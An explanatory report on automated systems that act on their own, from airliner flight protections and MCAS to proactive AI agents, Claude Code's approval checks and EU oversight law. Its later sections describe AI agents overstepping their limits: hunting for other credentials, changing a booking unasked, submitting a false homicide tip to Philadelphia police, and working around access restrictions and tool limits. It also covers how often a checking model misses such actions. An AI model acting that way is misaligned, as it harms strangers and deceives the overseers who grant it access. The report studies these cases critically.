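Airliner computers may block a pilot's command or only resist it. In normal mode, an Airbus's computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than about 2.5 times the force of gravity, however hard the pilot moves the stick. A Boeing 777 resists when the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can continue by pushing harder.

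Supporters of soft protection sometimes cite China Airlines Flight 006. In 1985 this Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and the crew pulled out at around 5 g. They damaged the aircraft but landed it safely. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have made them lose height they needed, although hard protection might also have prevented the dive.

The 2009 ditching of US Airways Flight 1549 in the Hudson River is a better example for the other side. Accident investigators noted that the Airbus's protections let the captain pull the stick all the way back at low speed without risking a stall. But the software also limited how far the nose came up in the last seconds, so the aircraft hit the water somewhat harder than it might have.

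Hard protection is most dangerous when its information is wrong. In October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight control computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The first time, the captain pulled back, but the aircraft initially didn't respond. Of the 315 people on board, 119 were injured. The computers compared data from all three units, but a flaw in their method for filtering out spikes let this pattern through.

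### Emergency braking, ground avoidance and autoland

Automatic emergency braking is the best test of Inagaki's argument because many cars have had only the warning. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared how often cars with and without these systems ran into the vehicle ahead.

| System | All such crashes | Crashes with injuries |
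|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% fewer | 20% fewer |
| Warning and automatic braking | 50% fewer | 56% fewer |

The car's ability to act thus roughly doubled the reduction in crashes and nearly tripled the reduction in crashes with injuries. Some of the difference may come from the car models themselves, since the systems weren't randomly assigned to them. In a later study, Cicchino found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but made no measurable difference on unlit roads at night, so letting the car act helps only when its sensors can detect the hazard.

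Automatic emergency braking sometimes activates with nothing in the way. In 2022 US regulators opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of such false braking. A following driver may not be able to stop in time, but the error usually lasts a few seconds and leaves the car slower than before.

The F-16 fighter has had automatic ground-collision avoidance since 2014. The system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it calculates that a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. The developers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. So the system waits until a pilot able to respond would almost certainly have done so. The pilot can override the system with a switch on the stick.

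Flying a working aircraft into the ground had accounted for about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. Warnings hadn't solved the problem because unconscious or badly disoriented pilots can't use them. In 2016 a student over Arizona blacked out in a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The F-16's automatic recovery system pulled it out from below 9,000 feet as the student was coming round. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, has credited the system with saving 13 pilots. There is no comparison group for that count, but one is hardly necessary when a pilot is unconscious in a supersonic dive.

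Emergency autoland can control an aircraft for the rest of its flight. Garmin's version, first certified for a light aircraft in 2020, chooses an airport, alerts air traffic control by radio, lands and stops the engine. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself if the pilot stops responding. A pilot who is well can switch it off.

Garmin's Autoland was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, and their company said they chose to leave the system on. One landing is far too few to estimate reliability, and we can't tell from this one what would have happened without the system. However, it does show that activating too readily is fairly harmless when the pilots can cancel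 and the system is flying the aircraft to a runway.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, also acted without the pilots' agreement. Boeing added it because the 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If the angle of attack became too great, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

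MCAS took its angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used the trim switches on the control column to bring it back up, and about five seconds after each correction MCAS started again. The captain countered it more than 20 times. After he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a similar sequence on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 killed another 157.

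Pilots could override MCAS, at least in principle. The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same aircraft, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and reached their destination. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and its safety analysis assumed that a crew would respond correctly within about four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds, so a pilot who took that long would face its full effect.

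Telling the pilots wasn't enough either. After the first crash, Boeing sent airlines instructions for dealing with the fault. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the electric trim, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

| | Emergency braking | F-16 ground avoidance | Original MCAS |
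|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for not waiting | The driver has too little time | The pilot may be unconscious or disoriented | None as urgent: MCAS was there to improve handling |
| What it does after a false trigger | Slows the car | Pulls away from the ground | Pushes the nose towards the ground |
| When it stops | When the car stops or the danger passes | When the aircraft is clear of the terrain | Briefly, then it repeats |

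All of these systems act before a person agrees, so that alone can't explain the failure. The number of sensors matters, but Qantas Flight 72 had three air data units and still pitched down. The direction and duration of a mistake seem at least as important. A crew could correct a single false activation of MCAS, but when there were more than 20, the pilots had to correct every one.

Boeing's redesign of MCAS, which US regulators approved in November 2020, compares two sensors and disables the system if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS now activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Disabling it when the readings conflict is acceptable because the aircraft can fly safely without it. Emergency braking has no such easy option, because doing nothing may be the worst choice if the camera and radar give conflicting readings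 about a pedestrian 20 metres ahead.

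## How do AI assistants and agents start work on their own?

A chatbot does nothing until somebody types a message. Its language model turns the text it receives into more text, and can't detect that it is Monday morning or that an email has arrived. An assistant that starts work on its own usually contains the same kind of model, but ordinary software around the model runs it when no user has asked for anything, supplies stored instructions and fresh information, and connects it to tools such as a browser or an email account.

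The trigger that starts an AI agent can be as simple as the one in an automatic lamp, but the user can leave much more of the agent's task unspecified. The designers of an emergency braking system chose what it does when it detects an obstacle, whereas a user can tell an AI agent to look after a trip and let the model work out what that involves.

### What sets the model running

Suppose a traveller has booked a flight to Lisbon and wants an assistant to deal with any problems. The software could run the model in several ways:

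| Mechanism | What starts the model or the exchange | What the traveller has already decided | What the model works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | The clock reaches 7 a.m. | The time and the task, such as checking the flight's status | How to do the task |
| Outside event | An email from the airline arrives | Which events count | What the event means and how to respond |
| Continuous watching | Something changes on the screen or in the inbox | What the assistant may see | Whether the change matters |
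| Periodic self-check | A timer runs out, say every 30 minutes | How often to check, and perhaps a checklist | Whether there is anything to do |
| Mid-task question | The agent reaches a choice or a restricted action | The task, and which actions need approval | Whether to ask, and what |

OpenAI added scheduled tasks to ChatGPT in January 2025. A user could request a news summary every morning, for example, and ChatGPT would prepare it whether or not the user was online. Pulse, introduced that September, also ran on a schedule, but users didn't have to choose a topic. It did research overnight based on their past chats and, with permission, their email and calendar. Users found out what it had researched when they read the results.

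Programmers often have outside events start an assistant. On GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, a team can have the Copilot assistant review every newly proposed change. Penda Health's AI Consult runs a check whenever a clinician finishes part of a patient's record. But outsiders may be able to start the agent too. Anyone who knows the traveller's email address can start the assistant by sending a message, which could contain instructions meant to hijack it, an attack called prompt injection.

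Google's Magic Cue, released on Pixel phones in August 2025, is an example of continuous watching. It can display flight details when the user phones the airline. The user doesn't have to define the event in advance, but has to give the software access to a lot of personal information.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, has a periodic self-check called a "heartbeat". By default, the software runs the model every 30 minutes to check whether anything on a checklist needs attention. If nothing does, the model returns a fixed reply that the software hides from the user. The model therefore decides 48 times a day whether to message the user. If it sends a needless message after 5% of those checks, the user gets two or three of them a day.

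Companies also build such agents on Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to rate almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Checks of a computer system's health during heartbeats scored 8.0 for autonomy, automatic meeting reminders 7.6, and monitoring email for urgent business messages 7.5. All three scored below 2 for risk. The scores are Claude's estimates, and some of the activity may have been simulated, but they suggest that the chores people let agents start on their own were mostly low-risk.

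A question that an agent asks mid-task is different because a person has already started the task. The agent takes the initiative in the conversation and then usually waits for an answer, so a question that arrives just after the user has gone to lunch can delay the work by an hour.

### Programming assistants that speak first

Programming is a convenient subject for experiments on self-starting assistants, because the software can read the code and researchers can test whether the finished program works. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, tested an assistant based on GPT-4o that offered suggestions in a chat window beside the code. It followed simple timing rules:

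- If the programmer paused for 5 seconds, it could make suggestions, but normally no more than once every 20 seconds.
- It held back while the programmer was typing, chatting or using an earlier suggestion.
- If the programmer ran the code and got an error, it offered help immediately.

Each of the 65 students spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, in random order. The "persistent" version waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20, offered five at a time instead of three, and lacked some of the prompts that guided the others.

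| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Participants who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the changed code | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | 12% | 47% |

The persistent version seems to have helped people complete their work about as well as the version with previews, but many participants found it distracting. People using it opened more suggestions per task than people with the basic version (9.5 against 6.4) and copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), although these differences weren't statistically significant. A company that measured only completed work could easily choose the persistent version and later find that its users had switched it off.

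The experiment doesn't show that speaking first caused the improvement. The proactive assistants could read the participant's code, while the ordinary one had only what participants pasted in. One participant liked the proactive version because "it had more context". A fairer comparison would include an assistant that reads the code but waits for a question. The comparison among proactive versions doesn't have this problem, but the persistent one differed from the others in three ways, so its frequency may not be the only reason people disliked it.

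Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 people use three versions of a programming assistant. One responded only to prompts, another also started exchanges based on what the programmer was doing, and the third did the same but showed where the AI was working and on what. Proactive help made people more efficient than prompts alone, but it also disrupted their work. The visible signs reduced the disruption and made the AI's work easier to follow. Some participants still worried about control and about how well they understood the resulting code, which they might later have to fix without help.

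Both experiments used set tasks in short sessions. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, a 2026 field study, Kuo and colleagues followed 15 professional developers for five days of their own work. The assistant intervened 229 times, about three times per developer per day. Developers engaged with 52% of suggestions that came at natural boundaries, such as after saving a finished set of changes, but dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task. This agrees with older research on interrupting people at breakpoints. The study is small, though, and a suggestion after finished work may be easier to act on than one about half-written code.

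### Testing when a model should offer help or ask

*Proactive Agent* (Lu et al., 2024) introduced ProactiveBench, which tests whether a model offers to do tasks when it should. Most agent benchmarks don't test this because they provide the task and check the result. ProactiveBench uses records of what people do on their computers, and at each point the model can propose a task or stay silent. Human annotators accepted or rejected sample proposals, and the researchers trained another model to imitate the annotators' judgements.

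The best model had an F1 score of 66.5%. F1 combines the share of needs a model met with the share of its offers that were welcome, and equals twice their product divided by their sum. The model offered help every time somebody needed it, but only 49.8% of its offers were welcome. A program that offered help at every opportunity would get almost the same score if people wanted help half the time, so a high F1 score is poor evidence that a model offers help only when people want it.

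*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens once a task is under way. It divides human involvement into clarification (supplying missing information), feedback (correcting a draft or partial result) and control (approving, vetoing or taking over an action). Either the person or the agent can start each kind. For example, an agent might ask which flight a customer wants, or the customer might mention it unprompted.

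In one task, a customer wanted to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights on the following day. When the agent worked alone, it kept the original business-class cabin and changed the booking without permission. When it worked as an equal partner, it asked about the cabin and flights, showed the customer a proposed booking and asked for permission before making the change. It also succeeded when the human led, but the conversation took 50% more turns.

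The full benchmark has 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. GPT-4.1 had these success rates in the two areas where the researchers compared all three arrangements:

| Area | Agent alone | Equal partners | Human volunteers information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

Human involvement helped a lot, but having the human volunteer information didn't always improve on equal partnership. When the simulated human did so, the agent completed eight research tasks it had previously failed, but failed seven it had previously completed. The information came at a fixed point, so it may sometimes have arrived when the agent had no use for it.

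The amount of human input was a poor predictor of success. When Claude Sonnet 4 worked as an equal partner, it delivered a research proposal in 87% of its tasks, with the human taking only 11% of the steps, but none of the proposals passed. Wu and colleagues concluded that the model had finished too early without consulting anyone. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the human took 41% of the steps in coding, but the success rate stayed below 2%.

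The benchmark also scores the quality of an agent's questions. In coding, GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 for asking useful, non-redundant questions but only 0.15 for making justified requests for authorisation. The model was good at identifying missing information but bad at identifying which actions needed a person's permission. A single score for asking at the right time would have hidden this difference.

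GPT-4.1 also simulated the human and graded the results in the main experiments. A simulated human replies at once and never tires of questions, so the benchmark can count interruptions but can't measure how annoying they are. This is a serious omission, because many students disliked the persistent programming assistant. The models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the success rates are mainly useful for comparing ways of working.

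### Who interrupts whom

Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, show how often real users and the agent stop each other. In 500,000 sessions, Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
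|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other clues to a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
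| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly a third of user interruptions supplied context or corrections. In some of these cases, the agent probably should have asked first, although a user may also remember a detail only after seeing the agent go wrong. Claude's own stops may not have been necessary. Claude classified the reasons for them itself, and Anthropic acknowledged that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

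By default, users of Claude Code approve each action before it happens. New users turned on automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

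This is plausible, but experienced users may instead interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from other users from the start. And an interruption rate of 9% doesn't show whether anyone was watching the other 91% of turns.

Watching may also get harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. That exceeds the limit of about half an hour that Bainbridge gave for watching something uneventful. Few programmers will watch an agent for 45 minutes, since they use it so that they can do something else. They are more likely to come back when it asks a question or reports that it has finished.

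### What routine approval is worth

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove that this is happening, because most of the requests probably deserve approval.

Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's requests for approval is dangerous. If reading a request properly takes five seconds, the user spends about 83 minutes reading for every dangerous one. A user who reads only one request in five and clicks "approve" on the rest will let through 80% of the dangerous ones, and the company will still have a record that a person approved them.

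Some dangerous actions are hard to spot because the agent is trying to help. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked for a job with a similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. In another, an agent that lacked the access it needed searched files for other credentials instead of asking. In both cases, the user started the task, but the agent went beyond what the user had agreed to.

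Auto mode replaces most approval requests with a second AI model that checks potentially harmful actions before they run. The checking model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one examines them. In Anthropic's tests, the combined system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few examples, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

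If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, these rates would produce about 8 correct blocks and 40 false ones per 10,000 actions. A person alerted to each block would soon learn to distrust the alerts. But here the agent normally receives the refusal and tries another approach, so a false block needn't take any of the user's attention.

A user who recognises every dangerous request they read would have to read at least 83% of them to do as well as the checking model. Anthropic considers auto mode worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, but better for someone who has turned off approvals altogether. It is probably also better for many people who still click "approve" without reading. In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that, according to a newer figure, auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases, but he agreed that it was better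 than constantly asking people for approval. He was more worried about prompt injection than about accidental damage.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A permission request protects the person who sees it, but an agent can also affect people who have never used it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Anthropic disclosed this and other incidents on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

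Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which a model had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". One of the pages described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Although nobody had asked the model to contact the police, it sent a tip saying it remembered "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, which contained no description of a suspect.

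The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They found it marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they also said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

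In other incidents in the report, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. In another, it submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. Some of the affected sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House.

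Anthropic attributes most of these incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This fits the incident with the paid data, but it doesn't fit the police tip very well, because the model could complete its task and no rule prevented it from sending the form. It failed to recognise that an example task for a test would be a false report to the people receiving it. A ban on submitting forms would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked harmless uses such as searching a library catalogue, and it wouldn't cover other ways a website might let the model bother strangers.

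The incident also exposes a gap in Horvitz's expected-value rule, which uses the user's own values to decide when a system should act. The developers running the test lost almost nothing when the model sent the tip. It could have harmed the victim's family and any detectives who followed it up, and neither group could adjust the agent's settings or stop it. Asking for approval would have helped only if the person approving had thought about them.

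Anthropic judged that the incidents it found had minimal real-world impact. Serious consequences do seem rare, at least in the data the company has published. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 calls in a sample of just under a million, and in many of them the person affected may not have known that an agent was involved.

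By the time it published its October report, Anthropic had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. Tests can often use copies of websites instead, but an agent that has to rebook a real flight needs live access.

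## How can a person stay in charge of a system that acts first?

A person in charge of an automated system must be able to see what it is doing, understand why, change it in time, and do so without anyone else's approval. Suppose an AI agent reorders supplies for a hospital. The usual tubing for the infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, is out of stock, so the agent orders another type that doesn't fit. A storekeeper supervises the agent and can cancel an order until the supplier ships it at 5 p.m.

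When the agent takes the initiative, each condition becomes harder to meet:

- Seeing: a storekeeper who orders tubing by hand knows that the order exists. When the agent starts it, the storekeeper has no particular reason to look, and the order is one of 200 that day.
- Understanding: the storekeeper didn't choose the new tubing, and has to work out why the product code has changed.
- Time and means: the time limit starts when the agent acts, whatever the storekeeper is doing then. Checking 200 orders at two minutes each would take 6 hours and 40 minutes.
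- Authority: the order goes ahead unless the storekeeper objects, and a manager may want a good reason for the objection.

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose the storekeeper notices 90% of bad orders, understands what is wrong with 80% of those, has time to cancel 70% of those, and feels entitled to cancel 90% of those. The hospital then stops only 45% of its bad orders. Giving the storekeeper complete authority would raise this to 50%. If the supplier shipped every order immediately, the hospital would stop none of them, however good the display was.

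Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "in the loop" hides the difference between seeing what a system does and being able to change it. Someone who keeps a friend in the loop passes on information and normally expects no action. In a control loop, information comes from the machine's sensors and instructions go back to the machine. A storekeeper who gets a nightly email listing the day's orders is in the loop only in the first sense.

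### Interventions and the self-parking car

Nobody can follow every automated process closely all day. In *Intervention User Interfaces*, Schmidt and Herrmann (2017) saw no point in trying, because people gain nothing by staying involved while a system does what they want. They proposed designing instead for interventions, which are actions that divert an automated system from its usual behaviour while it is running.

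Parking shows how initiative shifts from the user to the system. A driver who parks by hand checks the situation and corrects the steering or speed every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With parking assistance, the driver only chooses a space and starts the manoeuvre. With an autonomous car, the driver gets out and the car finds a space by itself. The driver gives fewer commands as automation increases, but may still know something the car can't detect, and needs a way to use that knowledge without going back to parking by hand.

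Ordinary controls are poorly suited to this. If somebody in a self-driving car presses the brake, they might want to stop here, slow down for a moment, or drive more slowly from now on. If they then release the accelerator, they might want a lower speed or might be giving control back to the car. Schmidt and Herrmann proposed six principles for avoiding such confusion:

1. The system behaves predictably, so that it doesn't surprise its users.
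2. Users can see when and how they could intervene.
3. They can safely try an intervention out, for example with a preview of its effects.
4. They can easily reverse both the system's actions and their own.
5. The system demands as little attention as possible.
6. It is clear who controls what at any moment.

The second and fifth principles conflict. A display that shows every option takes up attention, while an unobtrusive one may leave users unaware that they can step in. Schmidt and Herrmann acknowledged this conflict, but their principles don't resolve it. They adapted the principles from Ben Shneiderman's rules for interface design and didn't test them in an experiment.

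### Six levels of intervention

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) extends the idea from moving machines to decisions about individual cases, such as an order for goods or a job application. A system has "intervenability" if its interface brings together the interventions people might need and lets them see the effects.

In the parking example, if small children approach, the driver can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, the driver could take over the steering or tell the car to change direction earlier this time. The driver could also, at some risk, stand in front of the tree so that the car detects an obstacle.

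Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they take. The last column below applies them to the hospital's agent.

| Level | What the person does | Herrmann's example | Hospital supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the process or rejects a result | Pause parking until children have passed | Reject one order |
| 2 | Takes over in detail or corrects a result | Drive by hand past roadworks | Change the quantity in one order |
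| 3 | Changes data, limits or rules for the present case | Reduce speed on a scenic road | Leave last week's outbreak out of this order's forecast |
| 4 | Changes something to find out what happens | Raise an alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was needed | Keep a smaller reserve of one item and watch the stock |
| 5 | Changes what will happen for a future period or type of case | Water the garden less for some days | Buy no masks from one supplier until it fixes a fault |
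| 6 | Changes several connected processes | Delay several appliances until the sun is out | Hold orders for pumps, tubing and connectors together |

The ranking comes from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and Herrmann hasn't tested it on users. It also leaves out the effort of noticing a problem and deciding to intervene, which Herrmann treats as coming before the intervention. That may be the hardest part for the storekeeper, who can reject an order with one click but has to know the pumps to recognise that the tubing won't fit.

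### How an intervention differs from a stop or a new setting

An emergency stop ends the whole process, and restarting it can be slow and expensive, so people hesitate to use it. In Herrmann's example, cars that join a motorway close in front of a truck can trigger unwanted automatic braking, so some drivers switch the system off and then forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would let the driver suspend the system for a preset time, after which it would switch itself back on and signal that it had done so.

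The hospital faces the same choice. If the storekeeper can only shut down the agent, stopping the tubing order also stops the orders for gloves and syringes. A button that holds one order is much easier to use when the storekeeper is only 60% sure that something is wrong.

Reconfiguration, unlike intervention, changes the system permanently. Herrmann illustrates the difference with an office coffee machine. Someone who turns a knob to get more water in one cup has intervened. If the machine keeps that setting, the next person gets weak coffee without choosing it. People who share a system need to know that it will be in its normal state when they come to use it.

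Frequent interventions are a sign that the system needs reconfiguring. If truck drivers press the button at every motorway entrance, the brake needs different rules there. The organisation can discover this only if it records interventions and the reasons for them. Herrmann also wants a person to make the final decision about any permanent change, even when the AI proposes it.

Automatic resumption isn't always safe, though. In the 737 MAX crashes, MCAS resumed after each of the pilots' corrections. A system should resume only if the reason for the intervention is gone, which a timer can't detect. For the truck, a fixed time is probably good enough, because the driver soon passes the entrance. For the tubing, the hold should last until somebody has checked the pumps.

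Herrmann found only isolated examples of controls for intervening in an automated system, like the party button on a heating system, and no complete intervention interface. These interfaces will also be hard to study in a laboratory, because people intervene to deal with rare problems that nobody anticipated.

### Nine principles for a hospital's agent

An organisation can make it difficult for people to intervene even when the interface is good. The nine principles in the CIEHF white paper cover both the interface and the organisation. They fall into four groups, and the table shows how each one applies to the supplies agent.

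| Purpose | Principle | For the supplies agent |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the whole system | 1. Consider how the automation and everything around it affect each other | New tubing also affects pumps, storage and nurses' training |
| | 2. Expect automation to change people's roles, often in ways nobody intended | The storekeeper used to spot shortages while walking past the shelves, and now reads reports |
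| | 9. Expect some human work to become harder or to need more reliability | Stock counts must be accurate, because the agent acts on a wrong one immediately |
| Divide the power | 3. Specify what the automation can do, and when it may do it without oversight | It may reorder gloves alone, but may not substitute a medical device |
| | 6. State where authority, responsibility and control lie | A clinical engineer approves substitutes, and the purchasing manager answers for the agent's limits |
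| Keep people informed | 5. Make communication clear and unambiguous | The order begins with "Substitute: different connector" |
| | 7. Make sure people understand what the system is doing and why | Each unusual order comes with a reason and the stock figures behind it |
| Be realistic about supervision | 4. Accept that people will have to supervise, and help them stay aware | Each shift has a named supervisor who can see both the agent's plans and the real stock |
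| | 8. Don't assume that people can monitor well when they have little to do | Nobody has to skim 200 routine orders in case one is wrong |

The fifth principle is to keep people aware of the situation "at all times", and the eighth is not to expect too much of people who mainly watch, so the two are hard to satisfy together. The hospital can reduce the conflict by limiting what needs attention. If the agent may order only identical replacements by itself, and 10 orders a day involve a substitute, the clinical engineer can spend five minutes reviewing each one and finish in under an hour.

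This works only if the software reliably recognises a substitute. If a supplier changed the connector but kept the product code, the agent would treat the new tubing as identical. The hospital therefore still needs somebody to check deliveries, an example of the extra human reliability in the ninth principle.

### What a reviewer would ask for

A reviewer shouldn't be satisfied with an organisation chart that has a human in it. The design standard from the FAA requires tests in a realistic setting with representative users, both when the automation works and when it fails. It also rules out systems so dependent on automation that people can no longer recover from an emergency or do the job by hand. For the hospital, a reviewer could turn these requirements and the nine principles into a few requests:

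| The reviewer asks for | It counts as a failure if |
|---|---|
| A list of everything the agent may do alone | The software's actual permissions go beyond the list |
| A demonstration in which the night supervisor stops one order | The supervisor lacks the login, or the order ships first |
| The number of orders each supervisor checks, and the time available | The checks don't fit into the shift |
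| A record of interventions, with reasons | Staff make the same correction every week and nobody changes the settings |
| A day of ordering without the agent | Nobody on the shift knows how to do it |
| The name of the person who answers for bad orders | That person can't change the agent's limits |
| An account of what happened to the last person who stopped an order wrongly | The hospital punished an honest mistake, so the next person will hesitate |

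The last request concerns authority in practice. Herrmann argues that many employees will reject an AI's result only if their organisation protects or encourages such decisions. One angry phone call can deter even supervisors who are formally free to intervene.

If a supervisor has not intervened in six months, the agent may have made no serious mistakes, or the supervisor may have stopped checking the agent's orders. A reviewer can tell which only by finding out what the supervisor does when an order is wrong.

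### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has turned some of these conditions into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" systems while they are in use. These include many systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name.

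According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in such a way that its overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
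- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a button or something similar

A stricter rule applies when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls, generally for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk.

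Together, the two articles cover what an overseer can see and understand, and what means and authority the overseer has. Neither specifies how much time an overseer must have, although one needs some time to be effective.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, days before the first were due to start, because technical standards and national arrangements were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates:

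| System | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

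The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments, shows that the EU left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but the Commission may limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The EU also added machinery to the products, such as cars and aircraft, to which Article 14 doesn't directly apply. It softened a separate duty on staff training, so companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee any particular level.

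The hospital's supplies agent would probably not count as high-risk, since stock ordering isn't a listed use and the agent isn't a medical device. Its oversight would then depend on the hospital.

### Who has to prevent automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a specific cognitive bias. They find it odd that providers must make overseers aware of automation bias when many of its causes, such as tiredness, workload and the social environment, depend on the deployer. For example, a provider could design an excellent screen, but a hospital could then assign one person to check 600 orders a day. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read as requiring deployers to deal with the causes they control.

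They also worry that providers will only add a notice. A pop-up such as "You may be relying too much on this system" might satisfy a narrow reading of the law, but it wouldn't give overseers more time to check the system's results. It could also make overseers so distrustful that they reject good results.

Proving a violation would be hard too. If a storekeeper approves the wrong tubing, the cause might be automation bias, missing information or an ordinary mistake, and one can rarely tell which from a single decision. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine the working conditions. Time stamps could help, since 60 approvals in three minutes would mean the storekeeper spent an average of three seconds on each.

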